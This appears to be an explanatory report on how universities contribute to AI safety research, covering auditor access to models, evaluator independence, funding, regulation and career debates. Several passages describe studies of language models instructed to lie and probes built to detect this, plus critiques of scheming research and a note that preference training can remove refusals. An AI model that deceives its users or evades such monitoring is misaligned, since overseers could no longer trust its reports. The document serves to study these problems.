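|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect a developer who reports the answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, including the first hidden layer |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to the hidden layer nearest the output |

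The first task was to estimate the fairness gap, the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when probes were large, and larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This follows from the definition of the gap, which is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who sees the outputs already has the right information and mainly needs more of it. For a model that says yes to about half of each group, a simple comparison has a standard error of 0.5 with two people per group and 0.1 with fifty, and looking inside the model does not change those figures.

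In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however much data or compute it had, because a yes or no doesn't show which query it answers.

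Access ended the deadlock, with the numerical score behind the prediction adding 0.08 on average and the last hidden layer 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer, closest to the input, added another 0.05, probably because it preserves details of the question that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

This result depends partly on how cleverly the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute questions that the model answered the opposite way with similar confidence. When they didn't match the confidence, the model barely favored either answer on the substitutes, and its numerical score alone was enough to catch almost all of them. An auditor can't know in advance which method a developer will use. A company could also fake the hidden layers, although it would have to make several sets of numbers consistent with one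 another.

The third task used Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies from language models. A user asks a model whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instructions.

The results give a level curve that is easy to read. The scores are average AUROC, and the top-left figure is calculated from the gain that Goyal and colleagues report.

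| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

To score 0.90 without hidden layers, the auditor needs about 3,000 transcripts. With the layer nearest the output, she scores slightly above 0.90 with only 100, so access to that layer cuts the data she needs for 0.90 by a factor of more than thirty. For a score of 0.92, none of the tested amounts of data is enough without a hidden layer. For 0.98, she needs more data as well as hidden layers.

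Each hidden layer revealed after the first added 0.01 or less on average, so a company that withheld the rest would keep back little of use for this task. In the manipulation task, even the last layer revealed still helped. An auditor who trusts the company's responses can therefore accept less access than one who suspects the company of altering them.

The results also varied between models. Probes that used only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. The Mistral model was also the only one where more data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. A rule on access based on one company's model could be too strict or too lax for another's.

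With full access and the most data, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. When a model lied by choosing a wrong answer to a question from someone who said they wanted to do harm, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More data sometimes made the results worse, probably because the probes learned features specific to one kind of lie. The scores in the small table therefore show the value of access under favourable conditions, and an auditor could not assume that a probe would catch a real model's lies.

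Caution is also warranted because the first two tasks used tiny networks with five inputs and the third used a benchmark. The published level curves show the best of the 64 runs, chosen on the test data, which makes the results look better than a typical run. In the lie-detection task, the runs typically differed by only about 0.01, so the best was probably about 0.02 above average, which is small compared with the 0.13 that the first hidden layer added. Only someone who already has every level of access can draw these curves, so academics will have to draw them on open-weight models and hope that closed ones behave similarly.

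A university can easily afford this kind of study. The main runs for the fairness and manipulation tasks took about 1,930 and 1,290 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5,800 and $3,900 at the illustrative price of $3 an hour used earlier. No company had to give permission, and a research grant from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology funded the study. The results could help other evaluators decide what access to request. An auditor checking for discrimination might give up access to hidden layers in return for far more queries, while one checking for deception should insist on access to at least one layer.

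### Money, jobs and the next invitation

Critics have long doubted that academics are as independent as they seem. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's efforts to influence research. Among computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley whose funding they could trace, about half had received money directly from a large technology company. Counting past employment and other support raised the figure to more than four in five.

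This shows how common the ties were, but not that they changed anyone's findings. It also covered only four rich departments close to the industry, and only professors who disclosed enough to trace. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* later found that papers with company funding tend to cite other company-funded papers, which suggests influence over what people read and build on. It is weaker evidence about whether a professor would suppress a bad result. None of this research looks specifically at safety evaluation, where a sponsor would have the most to lose.

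The job market may influence evaluators more than grants do. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who gets a job offer from the company he is evaluating, at four times his salary, and who fears that the company won't invite him back if his report is harsh. Bak-Coleman argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting, and that the standard can't deal with evaluators' hope of future access.

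Universities have the same weakness, because a doctoral student who tests a company's model may later work for that company. A professor can protect the student a little by taking responsibility for the paper's conclusions. A department could ask students to declare job applications to a company while they evaluate it, as it might ask a professor to declare shares. The Future of Life Institute's pledge, under which its fellows give up half their pay if they work at a frontier company, also reduces the temptation to please a future employer.

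A tenured professor depends less on future access to a company's models than an evaluation non-profit does. If the company never invites her back, she can return to open-weight models or change her subject, and she keeps her salary. A non-profit that loses the trust of the main companies may have no work left. Wijk and colleagues admitted to this pressure, which exists even if nobody at the company mentions it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

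### Non-profits, government institutes and paid auditors

Some evaluators outside universities limit what they accept from AI companies. METR takes no money from the companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. David Sacks and others still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. AVERI, an auditing non-profit led by a former OpenAI policy researcher, has a similar policy but accepts free use of companies' models, according to MINT Lab.

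Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows the non-profit to accept money from developers and their employees but commits it to disclosing the proportion. In 2025, 32 per cent of its revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It had received nothing directly from the companies and had carried out no paid evaluations. Many university departments don't publish anything comparable, though readers may still object to Transluce's combined 38 per cent.

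Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations as closely connected to one another, to the industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good. He found that some people sat on several boards and some had worked at AI companies. These ties don't prove bias, and experience inside a company helps an evaluator know where to look. But the forum's members drafted conditions for a market in which some of them hope to work.

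Paid auditors have the most direct conflict of interest. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models, which is hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a pool or from governments. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

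| Evaluator | Who pays | Usual access | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | University salaries and outside grants, some from companies | Public products and open-weight models | Students' job prospects, and dependence on companies for anything deeper |
| Non-profit | Mostly donors, sometimes including company employees | Temporary, by agreement | The need for the next invitation |
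| Government institute | Taxpayers | By agreement with companies | Political pressure, and companies' power to withdraw |
| Paid auditor | The company | Potentially deep, under contract | The wish to keep the client |

Government institutes have public money and, unlike most universities, can handle secret information. Even so, UK AISI describes independent tests as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable, and does not claim that they can certify a model as safe. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who studies evaluation, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that results become less reliable as testing moves from a single model to several agents working together.

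Some of the trust problem may have a technical solution. In summer 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that neither side can inspect. The enclave kept AVERI's questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from AVERI. Both sides had to approve the code before the run, using a method that lets each check what hidden sections of the other's code can do. MINT Lab reports that the protection slowed the computation by less than 5 per cent. Legal work and code review took up much more of the effort.

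The pilot did not fully meet its design, because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's services helped verify the enclave. No one published a safety score. But the method addresses much of Bucknall and colleagues' concern about evaluators' privacy. If it becomes routine, a university lab could use it to test a closed model with questions the developer never sees. It would not help a researcher who needs to examine the model's hidden layers unless the company agreed to run code that analyses them.

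### What the law gives outside evaluators

Voluntary access can end whenever a company chooses, so evaluators have looked to legislators. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Lab's summary of AVERI's account. The code's rules on monitoring released models come closest to the 2024 letter's requests. Under them, signatories commit to give some outside evaluators free access and not to take legal or technical action against those who test in good faith under stated conditions. Companies still set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so professors who apply aren't entitled to access.

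Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent compliance audit every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, and developers must publish a summary of each audit. The developer hires the auditor. A university could bid for the work, but it would have to repeat much the same checks every year, which suits an accounting firm better than doctoral students who need new results.

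## The argument over whether universities are well placed to contribute

Some safety researchers think academia is too slow, too poorly funded and too attached to publishable problems to contribute much. Others think academics already contribute more than people recognize. Most of the arguments first appeared in forum posts and comments, where the two sides replied to each other directly.

### Leech's estimate

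In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. Gavin Leech, a doctoral student, wrote that numbers like this had helped convince him that safety was the best thing to work on. He later decided that the estimates were too low. He argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that they left out academics who studied related problems, such as why a system fails on noisy data, but would never call themselves safety researchers.

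Leech compared people at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind with all other academic computer scientists working on AI. Many in the first group were connected to effective altruism. He estimated the second group at 84,000 to 103,000 people.

Most of those academics do nothing that would help control a system far more capable than today's, so Leech needed to estimate what share of their work was relevant. He used this formula:

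relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes current systems safer. CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps make current systems safer. SL is the share of research on current safety that will still help with far more capable systems. The formula simplifies to SL × (C × CS + S). If no research on current safety helps with far more capable systems, SL is zero and so is the academic contribution, even with 100,000 academics.

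Leech put his values for these shares in an online calculator and told readers to replace them with their own. As an illustration, suppose 80 per cent of academic AI research is on capabilities and 5 per cent of that also helps current safety, while another 5 per cent of all academic AI research is directly on current safety. If 10 per cent of current safety research carries over, the relevant share is 0.10 × (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.05), or 0.9 per cent. Applied to 93,500 academics, the middle of Leech's range, this gives about 840 full-time researchers.

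Leech then assumed that this work was worth 80 per cent less than the same amount of work aimed directly at the problem, which cuts the 840 to about 168. For comparison, he used a review of the 2019 literature that listed about 110 safety researchers, most of them in or near the effective altruism community. With the same discount, the two groups would be equal if 0.6 per cent of academic AI research were relevant.

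Leech considered the model conservative because it left out industry, other disciplines and academics' influence on students and policy. He was highly confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in any particular figure.

### What the critics' discount does to it

Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood Research, replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. He gave Leech about a 30 per cent chance of being roughly right. He guessed that the effective altruist group did about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value.

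If 110 researchers produce 70 per cent of the value, the academics produce as much as 47 such researchers would. With the illustrative 840 relevant academics, that implies a discount of about 94 per cent. Vojta Kovařík, another commenter, was unsure how much less useful research is when the people doing it are not thinking about catastrophic risk. He thought the loss might be only 10 per cent, but would not have been too surprised by 98 per cent.

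| Discount on academic work | Whose view | Equivalent researchers | Compared with the 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Kovařík's low figure | 757 | 6.9 times |
| 80% | Leech | 168 | 1.5 times |
| 94% | Implied by Shlegeris's 70% | 47 | 0.4 times |
| 98% | Kovařík's high figure | 17 | 0.2 times |

With the headcount and the relevant share held constant, the result varies by a factor of 45 depending on the discount, which nobody had a way to measure. Leech asked for any proxy for productivity on the real problem that could replace his headcount, and later wrote of his essay that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

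Shlegeris's estimate is less damaging to universities than it looks. Leech thought that perhaps a third of the effective altruist group's work was done at universities, but he counted all of it as the group's. If that third is as valuable as the rest, universities account for about 23 of the group's 70 points plus the other 30, or 53 per cent of the total. The third is a guess, and some of the other 30 points may belong to companies. But Shlegeris was objecting to unfocused research, and universities do plenty of focused research, including at Russell's centre in Berkeley.

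Other commenters disputed how much academic work was relevant. One, who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics, believed that more than 90 per cent of research on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how models work inside. Another compared Leech's argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because many academics study animals. Shlegeris noted that Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from two decades, and two from effective altruists in a single year that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just ones he happened to know.

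A large number of papers can also hide a neglected subject. One commenter pointed out that neglecting one subject does little harm if another can replace it, but is serious if safety requires both. Silva and Oduro found two papers on control among the 2,182 they counted. If control turns out to be necessary, no amount of interpretability research would make up for that shortage.

Benjamin Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) adapted Leech's method for 80,000 Hours and gave a mean of 580 full-time technical researchers, with a 90 per cent range of 125 to 1,848. Two methods based on lists of organisations gave 196 and 267. The estimates depend heavily on whether one counts academics by guessing how relevant their work is or by looking for them by name. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) put the technical field at about 600.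 One commenter thought this was a significant underestimate, while the author said he might have counted too many people at some organisations.

With Leech's 80 per cent discount, academics would match the 600 researchers if about 3.2 per cent of academic AI research were relevant to safety, assuming the number of academics has not changed. In 2025 safety was the main subject of 6.4 per cent of papers at the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied. That figure includes papers from companies and from the 600, so the comparison is not conclusive. But much of the academic work is now aimed directly at safety, and the discount would be too harsh for that part.

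### Why Krueger chose a university

David Krueger's case for working in academia is based on influence, so it holds even if academics' research has little value. In 2021 he took a tenure-track post at the University of Cambridge and explained publicly why he had not joined a company. He could not think of any technical research he could do that would make more than a fairly marginal difference. He expected to achieve more by teaching students and persuading other researchers and decision-makers.

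Krueger argued that a professor at a leading university has higher status than a company research scientist, and that many academics regard employees of big technology companies as sell-outs. No company had convinced him that it was committed to reducing the risk of catastrophe. He also thought that radical changes in how governments regulate AI were probably necessary, and that companies would neither support changes that threatened their business nor let their staff campaign for them. His view gets some support from the former OpenAI employee who told Transformer about layers of policy, legal and communications review.

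Commenters raised three main objections. The simplest was that a tenure-track post at a top university is very hard to get. Someone replied that a candidate who fails can still become a research scientist at a company, since the two careers require nearly the same training. Krueger had been ready to move anywhere in the world, and would have reconsidered academia only if he could not get a post at one of roughly the top 100 universities.

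The objection about influence was harder to answer. A commenter asked whether someone working on the project that builds transformative AI would have more influence than a professor outside it. Krueger agreed that they would, but said it was hard to know in advance which project that would be. His reply is weaker now than in 2021 because a handful of companies have pulled far ahead. But someone could join the right company and still have no say in its decisions.

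A third commenter considered what might happen in language processing, where many people believed companies had produced nearly all the influential work of the previous three years. A professor in that field might do little useful research herself and have most of her effect through graduates who join those companies. Krueger suggested working with industry and lobbying governments for much more money. He was also more optimistic than most people about toy problems, simplified versions of a problem that a small lab can study.

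Even on this pessimistic view, universities would train the companies' safety researchers. A professor's influence would then depend on whether her graduates kept the concerns she had taught them once a company was paying them.

### Short problems and long ones

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, defends universities on nearly the same grounds that others use to criticise them. It accepts that academia is bureaucratic and slow, and that peer review is often poor, but argues that publishing forces researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems and that universities have experienced mentors. It concludes that the safety community could contribute most by turning its worries into well-defined subproblems that academics can solve.

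A commenter named Simon thought this would make things worse. He argued that because academics have to publish, they study what they can do with current models and choose subproblems that do not take long. They then optimise for the subproblem and lose sight of the difficulty it was supposed to represent. He thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years, "but we need it in 10". He would rather have a few more people as good as Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, than many good but less exceptional researchers.

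The reply was that breakthroughs come from people who understand a problem in detail, and that a little over-optimisation would be better than the field's inability to measure progress. The post's author pointed out that Claude Shannon had worked in an academic way. Shannon is an awkward example because he published his theory of information at Bell Labs, a telephone company's research laboratory. Bell Labs gave its scientists much of the freedom of a university, which suggests that the employer matters less than what it rewards.

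Another commenter, Steven, argued that no single kind of institution was right for everything. Some projects on his own list of safety projects clearly suited universities, and others were a terrible fit. He thought people who were already professors could do a lot at universities, while someone without the right credentials might do better elsewhere. The post's author agreed that people should decide case by case.

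Steven's distinction is more useful than a general verdict on academia. A problem suits a university if a student can make progress in a few years, the answer will still matter after the models change, and outsiders can judge whether that answer is right. Theory and much interpretability research meet these conditions, but maintaining a monitoring system for a company's agents does not, though it may be more urgent.

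Steven also expected that universities given money for a professorship in AI safety would relabel their professors' existing research and let them carry on as before, so he preferred to fund particular projects.

### Where three methods came from

The history of a few well-known methods is a small test of these claims, because people remember methods that worked. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning at Berkeley in 2016. They describe a game in which a person and a robot both score points according to what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot therefore does best by learning what she wants from her actions, and the person does best by acting in ways that teach it. An ordinary AI agent has a fixed objective and no such reason to keep learning what people want.

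The work needed hardly any computing power, and a company would have had little commercial reason to fund it. Berkeley researchers later studied when a robot that is unsure of its objective would let a person switch it off. Companies do not train their chatbots this way, however, so the idea has mostly influenced how researchers think about the problem. Simon might see the work as a sign that academics can work on core difficulties, though a sceptic might reply that their answers go unused.

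Learning from human preferences has a more mixed origin. In 2017 Christiano, then at OpenAI, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained to earn high scores from that network. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

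Universities had already published simpler versions of the method. TAMER, a 2009 method from the University of Texas at Austin that appears on Leech's list, lets a person train an agent by signalling approval or disapproval. By 2011, researchers in France had a method for learning from an expert's preferences between behaviours. The companies combined these ideas with deep learning and had the staff and computing power to develop them. A version of the method later became standard for training chatbots.

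Direct preference optimization, developed at Stanford, simplified the standard method of training chatbots on people's preferences. The standard method first trains a network to predict those preferences, then uses trial and error to make the chatbot score well on it. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that a lab could skip the separate network. For each pair of answers, their method directly raises the probability the chatbot gives to the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the probabilities it gave before training. Under the standard assumptions, the best result is mathematically the same as in the two-stage method.

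The Stanford team tested the method on models with up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by industry standards. They posted a preprint in May 2023 and presented the paper at NeurIPS that December. In April 2024 Meta announced that it had used the method, among others, to train Llama 3.

Universities and companies both contributed to preference learning, as the work moved from universities to companies, back to a university and then to companies again. Credit for interpretability is similarly divided. Steven pointed out that Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had made most of the progress on working out a network's internal mechanisms. The post's author answered that LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for explaining a model's individual predictions, came from academia.

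### Speed and scale

People who expect transformative AI within a few years have the best reason to avoid universities. Krueger thought academia would clearly become the better choice for someone starting a tenure-track job if transformative AI was at least five to ten years away, and for someone starting a doctorate if it was at least ten to fifteen years away. Leech advised people with very short timelines to do something other than work their way up in academia.

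Krueger replied that he was pessimistic about humanity's chances if powerful AI came very soon, whatever he did, so he preferred to plan for the case where his work could matter. This reasoning is sound only if extra research would make little difference on the short timeline. Someone who thinks a good safeguard could still prevent a disaster in 2028 should give that timeline a lot of weight, even if it is unlikely.

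The argument about timelines is mostly about careers. It applies less to professors, who can change subject this year without waiting to be trained. Direct preference optimization also shows that a university result can reach a major company in under a year, because companies read preprints.

The lack of frontier models is a more lasting handicap. As Transformer notes, less than a decade ago a university could have made the breakthrough behind GPT, since training a language model needed only a handful of GPUs. OpenAI made it in 2018, and universities have since fallen far behind in computing power. The history of direct preference optimization suggests that researchers can invent a training method using small models, but they can't use small models to discover how the largest systems behave when acting on their own for days, which many people in safety now worry about most.

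Krueger suggested scaling laws as a partial answer. These are regular relationships between a model's size and its performance, which researchers can measure on small models and extrapolate to large ones. They predict average error well but are much less reliable for a specific behaviour such as deception, which might appear only above a certain level of ability. University researchers extrapolating from small models could therefore fail to predict it.

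### Whether academic work speeds up AI

Academics may also do harm by advancing AI capabilities. One of Leech's critics argued that nearly all the effective altruist group's work helped safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream academic research was neutral or helped capabilities more. Leech accepted that an extra academic would probably do more for capabilities than for alignment. He also cited an estimate that university researchers were behind perhaps 80 per cent of the insights that had produced AI's abilities by then, which suggests that their work is both productive and potentially dangerous.

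Direct preference optimization is a good example of how hard it is to separate safety research from capabilities research. It makes it easier to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to build a useful chatbot, and anyone with an open-weight model can use it to train the refusals away. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, had the same problem on a larger scale, since training on human preferences helped turn language models into successful products. If this is an objection to academic safety research, it also applies to much of the safety research done at companies.

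Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Leech quoted in the comments, saw an advantage in the overlap because companies have a strong incentive to solve some alignment problems before they sell anything. A cleaning robot trained to minimise dust, for example, may throw away dusty valuables or tear open a cushion to get at the dust inside, and nobody will buy it until someone works out how to give it better goals. Leech worried that the alignment of weak systems might be correspondingly weak, and that the resulting products would attract more investment in capabilities.

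The work an academic would otherwise do matters more than whether her results are useful for capabilities. A professor who moves from improving image generators to studying how to monitor agents has taken effort away from capabilities, even if some of her results help companies build better agents. A safety researcher who leaves a non-profit for a department that expects her to beat benchmarks could have the opposite effect. Leech suggested that a large and respected academic field of alignment might replace some capabilities research, which would be much easier than persuading anyone to cut it.

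### Insularity and the ape-language comparison

The strongest argument for universities may be that they contain people who do not already agree. Transformer describes a safety community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members often live together, date one another and depend on a few donors. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that he found it much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". This is efficient, but people hired this way are less likely to ask the questions an outsider would.

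Such a community can also rush into one line of research. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, has drawn a surge of interest that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called "misguided". He attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its work on the subject. Whether or not Hendrycks is right, a field that gets its money and ideas from a small group has few people in a position to disagree early.

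The paper comparing research on scheming with research on ape language is by Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor, and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute. In the 1970s several teams taught sign language to apes and reported that the animals could combine signs into something like sentences. At Columbia University, Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and at first believed that Nim could do this too. When he reviewed the video recordings, he found that Nim was often repeating signs his teachers had just made. Terrace and his colleagues published the finding in *Science* in 1979, and most funding for the subject soon ended.

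Research on scheming may likewise rely on striking anecdotes and leave out the control conditions that would reveal a simpler explanation. Summerfield and his colleagues take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

The comparison only partly favors universities, however. The ape researchers held university posts and published in leading journals, yet they fooled themselves for years. The head of one of the projects, who had recordings he could check, corrected the mistake. A field that wants the same protection needs experimenters to keep and share complete records, but outsiders cannot easily insist on this when a company owns the model. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

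Professors can be insiders too, because an academic safety group may share its donors with the people whose work it reviews. Coefficient Giving, for example, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the risks of transformative AI, including universities. Much of the most useful scrutiny will probably come from statisticians, psychologists and security researchers who have no stake in the field and whose universities pay them anyway.

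### Research on people

*Studying People to Study AI*, from August 2026, identifies ethics boards, which check whether a study treats its participants properly, as an advantage universities have over most other organisations. Jessica Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about studies that collect data directly from people. Interviewees said that non-profits and companies often lack formal ethics review, which makes it hard for them to do high-risk research on people. A policy manager at one non-profit pays for student fellowships so that this research can take place in a university.

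A university's involvement in a study does not guarantee ethics review if a company collects the data. One example, which two interviewees mentioned, is Facebook's 2014 study of emotional contagion. The company altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to see whether gloomier posts made people write gloomier posts themselves. Two of the three authors had ties to Cornell University, but Cornell decided that its ethics board did not need to review the experiment because Facebook had run it.

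Ethics review also has drawbacks. One interviewee said that waiting for approval could interrupt a project. Yet when Bo and colleagues asked researchers how much various obstacles had held them back, on a scale from 0 to 4, complying with ethics rules averaged only 1.0, compared with 2.6 for lack of time, 2.3 for lack of money and 1.8 for finding participants. Technical researchers rated ethics rules at 1.6, against 0.7 for those who study AI's social effects, which suggests that the process is hardest for people who have not been through it before.

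Survey respondents rated damage to careers 0.9 on average and damage to publication prospects 1.0. These low scores suggest that tenure and publishing rules are not the main reason research on people is scarce. Lack of money and time comes closer to explaining it. One interviewee had a complete proposal for a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, but abandoned it after losing a grant. The survey could still understate career pressure, since it missed people whom that pressure had driven out of the field.

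Some obstacles are within universities. Several junior researchers said supervisors or institutions had discouraged them from studying people. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another worried that colleagues in a theoretical group would see studies of people as "woman" research and take her less seriously.

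In every discipline Bo and colleagues compared, researchers placed more value on studies of people than their current work reflected. But technical researchers preferred such studies less strongly than social researchers did, and they collaborated least with other disciplines. About 71 per cent of the sample worked in academia, and most participants came through one conference. People who volunteer for a survey about research on people probably like the idea more than their colleagues do, so the true resistance is likely to be stronger.

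A university can therefore have ethics review, psychologists and sociologists to consult, and researchers with no product to sell, and still not do the research because the supervisor wants another benchmark instead. Bo and colleagues recommend joint supervision across departments. This would cost much less than a new institute.

### When AI agents do the experiments

One commenter on Krueger's 2021 post doubted that human researchers would contribute much directly to advanced AI, because he thought huge automated systems would be better at searching for improved network designs. Five years later, AI agents can do a good deal of a doctoral student's daily work, which weakens some of the arguments above and strengthens others.

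In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a direct test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two NeurIPS papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

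Two rejections are weak evidence of how good the agents are. At NeurIPS's 2025 acceptance rate, two papers picked at random would both be rejected 57 per cent of the time. The original authors may also have judged answers that differed from their own harshly. The study does show that the agents could write and run the code but could not satisfy someone who knew the question well.

If that pattern lasts, it favours universities in one respect. Part of a company's advantage over a small lab is its engineers, but a professor with two students could use AI agents to run experiments that once needed a team. The professor would choose the question and spot bad answers, which academic training is supposed to teach. Safety research needs people who can do this, because a plausible but mistaken result about whether a safeguard works could do real damage.

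Agents would speed up whole projects less than they speed up engineering. Suppose a project takes six months, with three spent on engineering and three on choosing the question, interpreting the results and writing. If agents made the engineering ten times faster, the project would still take 3.3 months. Including a three-month wait for a conference's decision, the total would fall from nine months to 6.3, a saving of 30 per cent. Recruiting people for a study and getting ethics approval would take as long as before.

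AI agents would not remove universities' dependence on companies and might increase it. The best agents run on the companies' own models, so a lab testing a company's safety claims may have to rely on that company's agents or use weaker ones. METR and Redwood's investigators faced this problem when they used OpenAI's credits to help analyse OpenAI's agents. A lab could reduce the problem by using one company's model to check another's, or by using open-weight agents where they are good enough.

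The effect on training is harder to predict. Doctoral students learn to judge experiments largely by running them and finding bugs in their own code. If agents take over that work, a professor may get more papers from the same grant, but her students may become worse at recognising bad ones. She could ask them to reproduce some of the agents' results themselves, although conference deadlines will give them a strong incentive to skip it.
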